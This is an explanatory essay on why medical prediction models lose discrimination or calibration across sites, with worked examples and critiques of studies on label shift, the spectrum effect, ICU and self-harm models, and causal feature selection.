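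### A diagnostic test where the disease is rare

In anti-causal prediction, P(X | Y) is the same at both sites. At a threshold τ, sensitivity is P(f(X) > τ | Y = 1) and specificity is P(f(X) ≤ τ | Y = 0). Both depend only on P(X | Y), so they stay the same too. So does AUC, which is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. The only other requirement is that each site has some patients with the disease and some without it.

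The test in the earlier example of label shift had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 patients in a clinic where 20% have the disease, it gives 160 true positives and 80 false positives, so 66.7% of positive results are correct. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme where 2% have the disease, it gives 16 true positives and 98 false positives, so 14.0% are correct. The AUC is 0.85 in both places.

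A model that reported "67% risk" after a positive test would be well calibrated in the clinic but badly wrong in the screening programme. Staff who looked only at the AUC would not see the error.

### The simulation and the registry

Van Amsterdam illustrated the two results with simulated patients in three settings: screening, general practice and hospital. He fitted a prognostic and a diagnostic model in each setting and tested all six models in all three. The prognostic models' AUC changed between settings but their calibration did not, and the reverse was true of the diagnostic models.

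With his parameters, the disease in the diagnostic task is present in 20% of patients in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital, and the AUC is 0.76 in all three settings. A patient whose test value is halfway between the averages for the sick and the healthy has a risk equal to the prevalence, so a model from the screening setting would give that patient a risk of 20% in a hospital where the true risk is 50%. In the prognostic task, a perfectly calibrated model has an AUC of about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. The paper describes the hospital as the setting with high prevalence, but the prognostic parameters give it the same average risk as general practice, one third, and only the spread of risks is narrower. AUC can therefore fall from one setting to another even when the outcome is equally common in both.

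A simulation that builds in the assumptions can't show whether real hospitals satisfy them. For that, van Amsterdam turned to a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models. He found 1,170 external validations of 342 models with an AUC from both the original study and the validation, and calculated the relative change

δ = (AUC₁ − AUC₀) / (AUC₀ − 0.5),

where AUC₀ is the original figure and AUC₁ the new one. For example, *Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models* covers a model of death from acute heart failure whose AUC was 0.75 in its development data and 0.54 in South American patients. That is a δ of −0.84, a loss of 84% of its advantage over chance.

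If prognostic models are causal and diagnostic models anti-causal, δ should vary more among the prognostic models. Its variance was about 8.2 times as large among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 15.10).

The result fits the theory but is weak support for it. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and those covered 11 models. The source, the *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry*, listed 1,060 prognostic models and 23 diagnostic ones in its update to 2015. Dividing by AUC₀ − 0.5 may also have exaggerated the contrast. A fall of 0.05 is a relative change of −50% for a model that started at 0.60 and −12.5% for one that started at 0.90, so if the diagnostic models had higher original AUCs, their δ would vary less simply because the divisor would be larger. Many validations also test the same model, so they aren't independent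 observations.

The registry also had no quantitative data on calibration, so half of the theory went untested. Such data are commonly missing. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a review of prognostic models for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver. Nearly all the models in the review had a measure of discrimination, but fewer than half had any assessment of calibration.

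### When AUC and calibration both hold steady

Van Amsterdam argues that people should be less impressed when a model keeps both its AUC and its calibration at a new hospital than when it keeps only one. If the patients had really differed, one of the two measures should have changed, so stability in both "proves that the testing environments were not meaningfully different".

This is right under his assumptions when a model predicts a disease from its effects. If the disease is more common at the new site, every patient's odds of having it rise by the same factor, so the model's calibration will change unless it separates the sick from the healthy perfectly.

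For prediction from causes, "proves" is too strong, because the AUC can stay almost the same when the mix of patients changes. The two risk groups from earlier are enough to show this. At hospital A, half of the patients are high-risk and the average risk is 30%. At a second hospital, 26% are high-risk and the average risk is 20%. The AUC is 0.74 at both, and every predicted risk is correct at both. The second hospital has a smaller D in the formula for AUC (0.154 against 0.2), but its lower average risk also makes μ(1 − μ) smaller, and the two changes almost cancel out. In a footnote, van Amsterdam concedes that such cases "may be constructed".

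Collins and colleagues' covid-19 model had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.77 in all nine British regions. This suggests it would perform similarly in another region like those nine, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform in a place with very different patients, unless the nine regions differed from each other in similar ways. The AUCs alone can't show whether they did, but comparing the model's inputs and the frequency of the outcome across the regions would help.

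### Mixed inputs and unmeasured causes

Real models rarely fit into one column of the table. A diagnostic model may use both age, which affects the chance of having the disease, and symptoms, which the disease causes. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want dependable performance should use only causes or only effects where they can.

Mixing them is less harmful to calibration than this suggests. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) works through a graph in which measured causes C influence the outcome Y, which in turn produces measured effects E. If the sites differ only in P(C), then

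P_site(C, Y, E) = P_site(C) · P(Y | C) · P(E | Y),

and the first factor cancels when we calculate P(Y | C, E), so the risk given all the inputs is the same everywhere.

For example, suppose the two groups now have a 10% and a 50% chance of having a disease, and everyone takes the test from the screening example. A positive result means a 47% chance of disease in the low-risk group and 89% in the high-risk group, however many patients are in each. A model that uses both the group and the test therefore stays calibrated, but its AUC falls from 0.91 when the groups are equal in size to 0.87 when 90% of patients are in the high-risk group. A model that uses the test alone loses its calibration because it leaves out the group, which affects the chance of disease. Without the group, a positive result means a 77% chance of disease in the first population and 87% in the second.

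The more serious difficulty is causes that nobody measured. If they differ between sites, P(Y | X) can change even for a model that uses nothing but causes. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, analyse this with a very simple model of disease. Let T be a genetic variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, V any alternative cause that can take its place, and U the further causes that everyone with the disease must have. A person develops the disease if

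(T or V) and U.

Carriers of the variant develop the disease exactly when they also have U. If T, U and V are independent, a carrier's risk equals the share of people with U. In the paper's example, 25% of people in the original population have T, 30% have U and 15% have V. In the new population, the figures are 30%, 40% and 20%. A carrier's risk therefore rises from 30% to 40%, even though the same rule determines who develops the disease in both populations.

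A doctor who assumed the original risk still applied would tell carriers that their risk is 30%. One who assumed that sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, and adjusted for the rise in the disease's prevalence from 10.9% to 17.6%, would tell them 42.9%. The second answer is closer in this example, but if only the variant had become more common, 30% would have been exactly right and the adjustment would have introduced an error. To choose between the two, a doctor needs to know which causes became more common, and the new prevalence alone doesn't show that.

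*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* reports that six existing models of the risk of developing high blood pressure had good discrimination when tested on 17,852 people in Norway, with AUCs of roughly 0.77 to 0.79, but that all six overestimated the risk. A change in the measured causes alone couldn't explain this if the models were right for every kind of patient. Either they were wrong for some kinds of patient, or something outside their inputs differed, such as diet, treatment or the way doctors made the diagnosis. The AUCs can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

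### The spectrum effect

Medical students learn that predictive values depend on prevalence but that sensitivity and specificity don't. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", though it notes in brackets that they can vary in practice. The proof for anti-causal prediction expresses the same idea mathematically, but it assumes that the mix of cases is the same everywhere, both among people with the disease and among people without it.

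Patients with the same disease often differ between hospitals, because most diseases vary in severity. Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 89% in a hospital where four fifths of cases are severe, and 71% in a general practice where one fifth are. Doctors call this variation between groups of patients the spectrum effect. In terms of the graph, severity causes both the test result and the yes-or-no diagnosis, just as smoking caused both yellow fingers and cancer, so neither column of the table applies. Van Amsterdam acknowledges this limitation.

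*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how even ordinary measurement error can make a test's accuracy vary between populations. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. An error of a few tenths can change the diagnosis of someone at 6.9 but not of someone at 5 or 12, so the test's accuracy depends on how many people are close to the threshold. In the paper's simulation, lowering the population's average value made the disease rarer, reduced sensitivity and raised specificity.

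They also describe an imaginary doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have such an infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. With those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the chance 50%. The doctor allowed for prevalence correctly both times, but the first study had left out the hard cases, and adjusting for prevalence can't correct for that.

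Usher-Smith and colleagues expect a test to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in primary care, where disease is rarer and milder, than in a hospital. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients before and after referral to a specialist, and none showed the expected pattern. Before referral, seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, four were lower on both, and two were higher on both. The sensitivity of coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough was 0.30 higher before referral, while that of ultrasound for sinusitis was 0.22 lower.

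Some of this may be chance, since many of the comparisons rested on a few small studies and the confidence intervals for six of the seven signs and symptoms overlapped. But Vijfschagt and colleagues also suggest reasons the direction could differ. A general practitioner who fears missing a melanoma may call more moles suspicious, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. With ultrasound, milder disease and less experienced examiners could both lower sensitivity. A hospital therefore can't rely on a standard correction for referral to predict how a test will do on its own patients.

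## What happened when models were moved between hospitals and countries

Emergency departments in different European countries record self-harm in very different ways, and a model built on their records did much worse in countries that had supplied no training data. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* (Giustini, Pitidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which was built on the European Injury Database, a collection of emergency department records from many countries. Every patient in the data had come to hospital after harming themselves, and the model estimates whether the patient's record notes an earlier episode. Previous self-harm is the strongest predictor of suicide, but doctors in a busy department may not hear of it, and a high score could prompt them to ask. The model's 14 inputs include age, the type of injury and the place where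 it happened. The researchers left out the country and the year.

The model's AUC was 0.800 when it was tested on a random fifth of the records. When it was trained on records from before 2020 and tested on later ones, the AUC was 0.674. When 14 countries were divided into five groups and each group was left out of training in turn, the AUC averaged 0.658, which means the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5).

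### How recording habits came to look like clinical signs

The database has a field for previous self-harm, which staff can complete with yes, no or unknown. In the original 62,467 records from 18 countries, 86% of the entries were "unknown". Whether an entry was unknown depended mostly on the country. A model given only the country could distinguish unknown entries from known ones with an AUC of 0.948. The Netherlands, Denmark and Slovenia had no known entries, so Giustini and colleagues removed these countries' records. In the other 15 countries, they grouped "unknown" with "no". After these changes, 26,554 records remained, of which 13.7% were positive.

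That choice makes sense because staff seem to complete the field for previous self-harm more readily when the answer is yes. In Sweden they completed it for only 3.1% of patients, and 97.1% of those entries were positive. In Romania they completed it for 90.5%, and 32.1% were positive. Dropping the unknown entries would have made previous self-harm look almost universal in Sweden. But counting them as negative makes 3% of Swedish records and 29% of Romanian ones positive, even if the same share of patients in each country had harmed themselves before.

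A model can use this difference only if its inputs reveal the country, and these inputs did. The researchers trained a second model to predict the country from the same inputs, and it was right for 95.3% of records. They compare this with the 6.7% expected from guessing at random among 15 countries. Guessing Sweden every time would be right for about a third of the test records, which is still far below the model's accuracy. The most useful inputs were the codes for the object involved, the patient's activity and the mechanism of injury. Giustini and colleagues attribute this to national coding habits, not to real differences in injuries.

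A model could score well above chance on combined Swedish and Romanian records by using only the patient's country. At the rates above, about 30 of 1,000 Swedish records and 290 of 1,000 Romanian records would be positive. Romanians would then make up 290 of the 320 positive records and 710 of the 1,680 negative ones. If a model gave every Romanian patient the same high score and every Swedish patient the same low one, its AUC would be ½ + ½(0.906 − 0.423) = 0.74. Its AUC within either country would be 0.5, because it couldn't distinguish between patients from the same country.

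The model's most influential feature was the entry "unspecified" in the field for what had led to the self-harm, which appeared in 58.5% of negative records and 27.2% of positive ones. This feature, too, probably reflected how thoroughly staff had filled in the form. When the researchers refitted the model using only patients with a known yes or no, it dropped out of the ten most influential features. Including the year of attendance raised the AUC on the random split from 0.800 to 0.810, but lowered the average AUC in held-out countries from 0.658 to 0.646.

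Giustini and colleagues call the traces of country in the inputs only a "plausible" explanation for the drop. They are right to be cautious, because they did not remove the national codes and measure how much of the drop remained. The database also has no patient identifiers, so records of the same person may have ended up on both sides of the random split and inflated the AUC of 0.800. The AUC fell almost as far on later records from the same countries. Changing recording habits could also explain that drop, since the share of unknown entries fell from 97.7% in 2008 to 67.9% in 2016 and then rose to 80% or more. So could real changes in who came to hospital during and after the pandemic.

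### When staff take measurements

Intensive-care staff may measure a patient more often when they are worried, so the timing of measurements can help to predict death even without the results. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this timing also helps prediction at other hospitals. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients from one US hospital, the source of the public MIMIC databases. The simplest model mainly used the latest value of each measurement 48 hours after admission. A second added trends and variability, and a third also added when and how often staff took measurements. Pike tested the models on later patients from the same hospital and on 43,878 patients from 204 hospitals in eICU, a US database.

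| Inputs | AUC, same hospital, later patients | AUC, 204 eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Adding trends improved the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 in both places. Adding measurement patterns helped a little at the original hospital and not at all in eICU. Pike's main measure was log loss, which captures the error in predicted probabilities. By that measure, the patterns made predictions slightly worse when every eICU hospital counted equally, and they helped at only 48% of hospitals. The model with trends still had an AUC 0.05 lower in eICU than at the original hospital.

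In the other direction, models trained on eICU did benefit from measurement patterns, both at eICU hospitals that Pike had left out of training and at the MIMIC hospital. This was still true when Pike cut the training data to 7,762 patients. Adding patients from the MIMIC hospital to the original training data did not produce a clear benefit in eICU. Pike suggests that the variety of measurement practices in the training data may matter more than the number of patients. The results fit this, but Pike acknowledges that the MIMIC and eICU patients also differ in other ways.

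Pike also altered the records directly, which is better evidence about cause than a comparison of hospitals. One experiment kept about a quarter of each patient's measurements, either chosen at random or spread over the 48 hours. Compared with random selection, spreading them out reduced log loss by 0.043 for the model with measurement patterns and by only 0.007 for the model with trends alone. Both versions had the same number of measurements, so the model with patterns depends heavily on when measurements are taken. In eICU-trained models, the patterns improved predictions on the original records but worsened them when three quarters of the measurements were deleted. Retraining on equally sparse records made the patterns helpful again.

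These experiments show that a changed schedule can make such a model perform worse, but not that different schedules caused the disappointing result in eICU. Deleting measurements also removes information about the patient's condition, and hospital staff don't skip measurements at random.

### A blood-pressure model that did worse than the average

Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, also moved models from MIMIC to eICU. Their models estimate a patient's average blood pressure over an intensive-care stay from other information, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. They report R², the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for. Predicting the average for everyone gives an R² of zero, and a negative R² means the predictions are worse than that.

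A model that used 22 inputs to predict systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, had an R² of 0.248 in MIMIC and −0.024 among 1,060 eICU patients. eICU lacked six of the inputs, so Azam and Singh filled them in with median values from MIMIC. To check whether this had caused the drop, they built another model from 16 inputs that both databases contain. Its R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, so the missing inputs cannot fully explain the drop.

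Azam and Singh also conclude that the model with 16 inputs did worse in eICU than the one with 22. But the typical error (root mean square) they report is smaller with 16 inputs (17.32 mmHg) than with 22 (18.69 mmHg). On the same patients, a smaller error of this kind always means a higher R², so either the two tests used different patients or one of the figures is wrong.

They propose three causes for the failure, but none of their experiments separates them. The sites may differ in the distributions of their measurements, the kinds of patients they treat and their measurement protocols. Importance weighting did not help, which suggests that the problem is more than a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). They also tried recalibration, but they fitted it to MIMIC patients, so it was not designed to correct for anything specific to eICU. Pike's mortality models still had AUCs of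 about 0.8 after the same move, so the two databases are similar enough for some models to be useful in both.

### Changing the patients, the outcome or the database

Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, separately varied the patients, the definition of the outcome and the database. They built 475 models to predict nine conditions, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis, over the following year. Five of their seven databases came from the United States, one from Germany and one from Japan. They used three groups of patients: people with a healthcare visit in 2017, people with a flu vaccination that year, and people in the database on 1 January. They also defined each condition in at least three ways, for example by any diagnosis code or only by a diagnosis during a hospital stay. Then they tested each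 model on every combination of database, patients and definition for its condition.

When they changed only the patients or only the definition, the AUC hardly moved, but calibration was unstable. When they changed the database, both were unstable. (These findings come mainly from the 237 models whose data included at least 1,000 patients with the outcome, since smaller numbers make both the models and the tests less reliable.)

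The steady AUC offers limited reassurance because the same people could belong to more than one of the three groups, and the definitions were careful variants of one another. A change of definition can matter much more, as Dutta and colleagues found for sepsis.

The unstable calibration is surprising because these are prognostic models, and in theory their risks should stay correct if their inputs are causes and only P(X) changes. But most of the inputs are codes for past diagnoses, drugs and procedures, which don't capture why someone went to a doctor. Someone who has just gone may be at higher risk than someone with the same codes on 1 January, in which case P(Y | X) would differ between the groups. Reps and colleagues did not test this explanation.

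Moving a model to another database changes several things at once, including the patients, the meaning of the codes and the available inputs. Reps and colleagues did not separate these effects or compare moves between countries with moves between American databases, so their study can't show how much of the instability comes from moving a model to another country.

### Moves within one country

Some models lose little performance when they move within a country. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used eICU data on 70,126 stays at 179 US hospitals. To test moves between individual hospitals, they took the ten largest, trained a model to predict death on 1,631 stays from each, and tested it at the other nine. The median change in AUC was −0.018. The middle half of the results ranged from a fall of 0.065 to a rise of 0.032,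 so the AUC rose in at least a quarter of cases. For models from the hospital with the most patients, the median fall was much larger, at 0.087.

When Singh and colleagues pooled the hospitals into four regions of the United States, the median change between regions was −0.001. Pooling exposes a model to more varied hospitals, but the researchers also increased the training data from 1,631 to 5,000 stays. At a typical death rate of 4% to 9%, 1,631 stays include about 65 to 150 deaths, so some of the instability between single hospitals may come from small samples. The study can't separate the effect of sample size from the benefit of variety.

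The steady AUC between regions also hid differences between groups of patients. Among patients who died, the share that a model had failed to flag typically differed by 4 percentage points between racial minority and majority patients. For moves between single hospitals, the typical difference was 9 points. Singh and colleagues looked for reasons using a method that infers causal graphs from data. They hypothesize that differences in racial composition and clinical measurements contributed.

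Later studies within one country have found larger drops. Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, took models for children with suspected appendicitis from a hospital in Regensburg and tested them at one in Düsseldorf. The best model's AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.96 to 0.85. Adding 80% of the Düsseldorf patients to the training data raised it to only 0.87, though this figure is imprecise because only about 60 children were left for testing.

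The researchers point to differences in patients and clinical practice. Surgeons operated on 38.4% of the children in Regensburg and 80.5% in Düsseldorf, which may have affected the score because the diagnosis was defined differently for children who had surgery. They were diagnosed by examining the removed appendix, and the other children by a rule based on a symptom score and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound, both of which are also inputs to the model. If the Regensburg data used the same rule, as the study implies, most of the diagnoses there could be worked out from the inputs. That would make a score of 0.96 easier to reach in Regensburg than in Düsseldorf, even if the model recognised appendicitis equally well in both. It would also help explain why retraining did not restore the original score.

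A study of American nursing homes shows that a drop in performance can depend on what the model predicts and what inputs it receives. The Computational Barthel Index Tool, developed with records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, predicts whether a patient will need help with nine everyday activities, such as bathing, dressing and walking. Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, tested it on 843,836 nursing-home patients from outside that system. One version of the tool uses a previous assessment of the patient's abilities and the other does not.

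| Prediction for | Without previous assessment: veterans | Without: nursing homes | With previous assessment: veterans | With: nursing homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.947 | 0.940 |
| 3 months ahead | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.876 | 0.738 |
| 6 months ahead | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.808 | 0.742 |
| 12 months ahead | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.772 | 0.735 |

The figures are AUCs averaged over the nine activities. When the tool had a previous assessment, it kept nearly all of its performance for the patient's current state, probably because someone who recently needed help with bathing usually still does, whichever system provides their care. Without that assessment, the tool had to rely more on diagnoses and demographics, and its predictions for later months were not much better than chance.

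The drop in AUC does not seem to be explained by sex, although 97% of the veterans were men and most of the nursing-home patients were women. When predicting current needs in the nursing homes, the version without a previous assessment had an AUC of 0.695 for men and 0.687 for women, so the drop from 0.795 was about as large for men as for women. The nursing-home patients were also older and more dependent, and Ngana and colleagues did not work out which differences mattered. Unlike the appendicitis models, the tool recovered much of its discrimination after adaptation to local data. With the full adaptation set, it did about as well as a model built from scratch on nursing-home records.

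### Moves between countries

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues harmonised four intensive-care databases from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, covering 334,812 stays. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. Within a single database, AUCs ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87, but they usually fell when a model was tested on another database. The largest drop (0.200 in the paper's summary and 0.210 in its results) occurred when a kidney-injury model trained on the Dutch database was tested on eICU, a US database.

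Models transferred best between the two American databases, MIMIC and eICU. Differences in the patients, and not only the national border, may explain this. In the Dutch database, 72% of admissions were surgical, while in eICU 79% were medical. The typical stay was also about twice as long in the American data.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also found that a model can score higher on data from elsewhere and still do worse than a model trained on that data. Their sepsis model from eICU had an AUC of 0.749 in eICU and 0.769 in MIMIC, but a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC, so comparing the eICU model's two scores hides how far it fell short of a local model.

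Training on several databases reduced the losses in performance. A model trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best model trained on only one of the three. Kidney injury was sometimes an exception, and the pooled models often overestimated risk. Five training methods designed to make models more robust did not consistently improve on simple pooling. Pike's later finding about measurement patterns also supports training on varied hospitals, but this does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Giustini and colleagues' self-harm model was trained on data from at least seven countries in every held-out test and still averaged only 0.658.

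Two studies from 2025 had contrasting results. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* tested a Dutch model that predicts how long a transplanted kidney will last in a child. Its AUC for ten-year graft survival was 0.77 in Dutch patients, 0.63 in 356 German patients and 0.60 in 1,622 French patients. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* reports a model, from an international group of hospitals, that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will remove. In 174 patients from outside the development data, its overall AUC was 0.78, comparable to its internal result.

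Even this successful model had two problems that a single overall figure would have hidden. Its AUC for near-total removal, the middle category, was 0.59, with a confidence interval that began at 0.50. Its calibration was also slightly worse than in the internal test, and it was overconfident when it predicted complete removal.

The Dutch kidney model lost 0.14 in Germany and 0.17 in France. The appendicitis model lost 0.11 between two German cities, and the version of the Barthel tool without a previous assessment lost between 0.10 and 0.17 within the United States. These models predict different things, so comparing their losses can't isolate the effect of crossing a border. However, large drops also occurred within a single country.

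### How often performance falls

Most models are never tested this way. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review of 169 studies that used AI to detect or predict chronic kidney disease, found only 21 with an external test. In 136 studies, the reviewers could not identify any independent test data. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of studies in intensive care, found external tests in a third of them. Where those studies allowed a direct comparison, the AUC was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower in the external test.

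These figures may not represent the models that nobody has tested elsewhere. Azam and Singh argue that researchers rarely publish negative results. If so, the published drops are too small on average. A typical drop is also not much help to a hospital considering one particular model. *Accuracy of Using Weight and Length in Children under 24 mo*, a 2025 review of ways to predict childhood obesity, found three studies with external tests in which the change in AUC ranged from a rise of 0.06 to a fall of 0.20. The larger changes came with large demographic differences between the groups of children, but the reviewers still found the changes "difficult to anticipate".

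## Whether models built on causes hold up better in new places

Since losses in performance are hard to anticipate, some researchers propose making models less dependent on local circumstances by using only the causes of an outcome as inputs. Smoking, for example, should damage lungs in much the same way everywhere, whereas the practice of drawing on the skin beside a lesion varies between clinics. A theorem supports this proposal, and several training methods rely on the same idea. On real data, however, models that used every available input have done better than those limited to causes.

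### The guarantee for the worst case

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, summarise the theorem before testing whether it helps in practice. The outcome arises as

Y = f(direct causes of Y) + ε,

where ε is noise with an average of zero. The theorem needs three assumptions. The function f and the noise are the same at every site. The model's inputs X include all the direct causes of Y. A new site differs from the old ones only through interventions on X, which means that something outside the system sets the inputs to new values, however extreme, and overrides whatever normally determines them. Under these assumptions, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than f.

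For squared error, the proof is short. If an intervention sets the inputs to x, the outcome is f(x) + ε, so a predictor g has an expected error of

Var(ε) + (f(x) − g(x))².

The error of f is always Var(ε). Any other predictor g has a larger error for some x, and if f and g are both linear, that error can be arbitrarily large.

This guarantee is strong because it covers hospitals that have supplied no data, but it concerns worst-case performance. At a hospital where the inputs arise much as they did in the training data, a model that uses symptoms as well as causes may be more accurate, because symptoms contain information about the outcome that the causes don't.

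An invented example shows both sides. Let X1 be exposure to some toxin, Y the severity of the disease it causes, and X2 a blood marker that rises with the disease:

Y = X1 + e and X2 = aY + u.

X1, e and u are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number a measures how strongly the marker responds to the disease, which could depend on the laboratory or on local treatment. At the hospital where developers build the model, a = 1.

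The causal predictor is X1. Its error is the variance of e, which is 1 whatever the value of a. The best predictor from both inputs at the first hospital is (X1 + X2)/2. X1 and X2 each differ from Y by an independent error with a variance of 1, so averaging them halves the error to 0.5. The causal predictor therefore has twice the error at the first hospital, but its error stays at 1 if a changes.

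### Searching for stable relationships

Developers rarely know all of an outcome's direct causes. Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues, tries to identify them by comparing sites. It assumes that the relationship between the outcome and its direct causes is the same at every site, and that other relationships change. As Nastl and Hardt describe it, the method tests every subset of the features and keeps the subsets that predict the outcome equally well across sites. It then calculates a confidence interval for each feature's effect, and the features whose effects differ significantly from zero are the presumed causes.

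Suppose that a second hospital joins the example, where a = 0.5 and exposure is more varied, with a variance of 4. There are four subsets to test:

- No features: the variance of Y is 2 at the first hospital and 5 at the second, so this subset fails.
- X2 alone: the best weight on X2 is 0.67 at the first hospital and 1.11 at the second, so this fails too.
- X1 and X2: the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at the first hospital, and 0.8 and 0.4 at the second, so this also fails.
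- X1 alone: the best weight is 1 and the error is 1 at both hospitals, so this subset passes.

The method works here because exposure varies more at the second hospital. If X1 had the same distribution at both, the subset with no features would pass too, and the method could not single out X1. The method therefore needs sites that differ in useful ways. It also needs a manageable number of features, since 25 features have more than 33 million subsets.

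Invariant risk minimization, from Arjovsky and colleagues, avoids this search. A model first converts the inputs into a representation φ(X), which is a new set of quantities calculated from them, and then applies a predictor f to that representation. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, pools the data from all sites and makes the total error as small as possible. Invariant risk minimization adds a condition, which Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, state as follows:

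minimise Σ R_site(f ∘ φ), where f must be the best predictor from φ(X) at every training site.

In the example, φ(X) = X1 meets the condition because the best multiplier for X1 is 1 at both hospitals. Passing on both inputs unchanged does not, because their best weights differ between the hospitals. But the mixture 0.92·X1 + 0.19·X2 also has a best multiplier of 1 at both hospitals, and its errors, about 0.71 and 0.86, are smaller than those of X1. The method would choose the mixture, even though the marker's link with the disease is unstable. The multipliers match by coincidence, which data from more hospitals would probably reveal. Nastl and Hardt cite work by Rosenfeld and colleagues on other major failures.

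### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested the general idea on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task is a table with a row for each person or institution and a column for each feature, and the rows are divided into groups called domains. They trained models on some domains, then measured accuracy, the share of correct classifications, in those domains and in one held out from training.

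Before training, the researchers sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The arguably causal group adds features that plausibly affect the outcome, including those that the outcome may affect in turn. Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome.

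For a diagnosis of diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and strokes were among the anti-causal features.

Nastl and Hardt explain their choices in detail for seven tasks:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | What separates the domains |
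|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | Race |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | Body mass index |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | Type of insurance |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | Division of the United States |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | Education |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | Region of the United States |
| Answering a question correctly | 15 | 13 | 9 | School |

The main comparison used about 42,000 models, ranging from decision trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the training domains and in the held-out one. Models using only the features classed as arguably causal came second, and models using only those classed as causal came last.

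In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in new places for models with all the features than for the causal models. The drop was smaller for the causal models only when predicting death in hospital, where the models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Adding effects of the outcome (anti-causal features) to the causal or arguably causal features also improved accuracy in the held-out domain, in all five tasks that had them. Yet on their own, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the held-out domain.

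The specialised methods didn't help either. In the eight tasks with enough training domains for invariant risk minimization and similar methods, none of these methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. Another algorithm for finding causes classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

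Nastl and Hardt may have sorted some features wrongly, so they also tested removing or adding one feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets in most tasks. They found only one exception, in predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Accuracy at new schools rose when they removed the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of the pupil's success, so the exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

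I would not read every one of these results as a fair trial of the theorem.

For death in hospital, the causal set had five of the 7,491 features and left out the vital signs that staff check routinely. A model given little more than a patient's age, sex, ethnicity and build lacks most of the direct causes of death, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. The comparison with arguably causal features is more informative because those sets are much larger, and models using them didn't perform best on any task either.

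The study is also indirect evidence about moving a model to another hospital or country. At least seven of the 16 tasks are clinical, but the three in the table divide people by race, body mass index or insurance rather than by hospital or country. The records for death in hospital come from MIMIC, which covers a single hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues' test across three countries is more direct evidence, and special training methods gave no consistent improvement over simple pooling there either.

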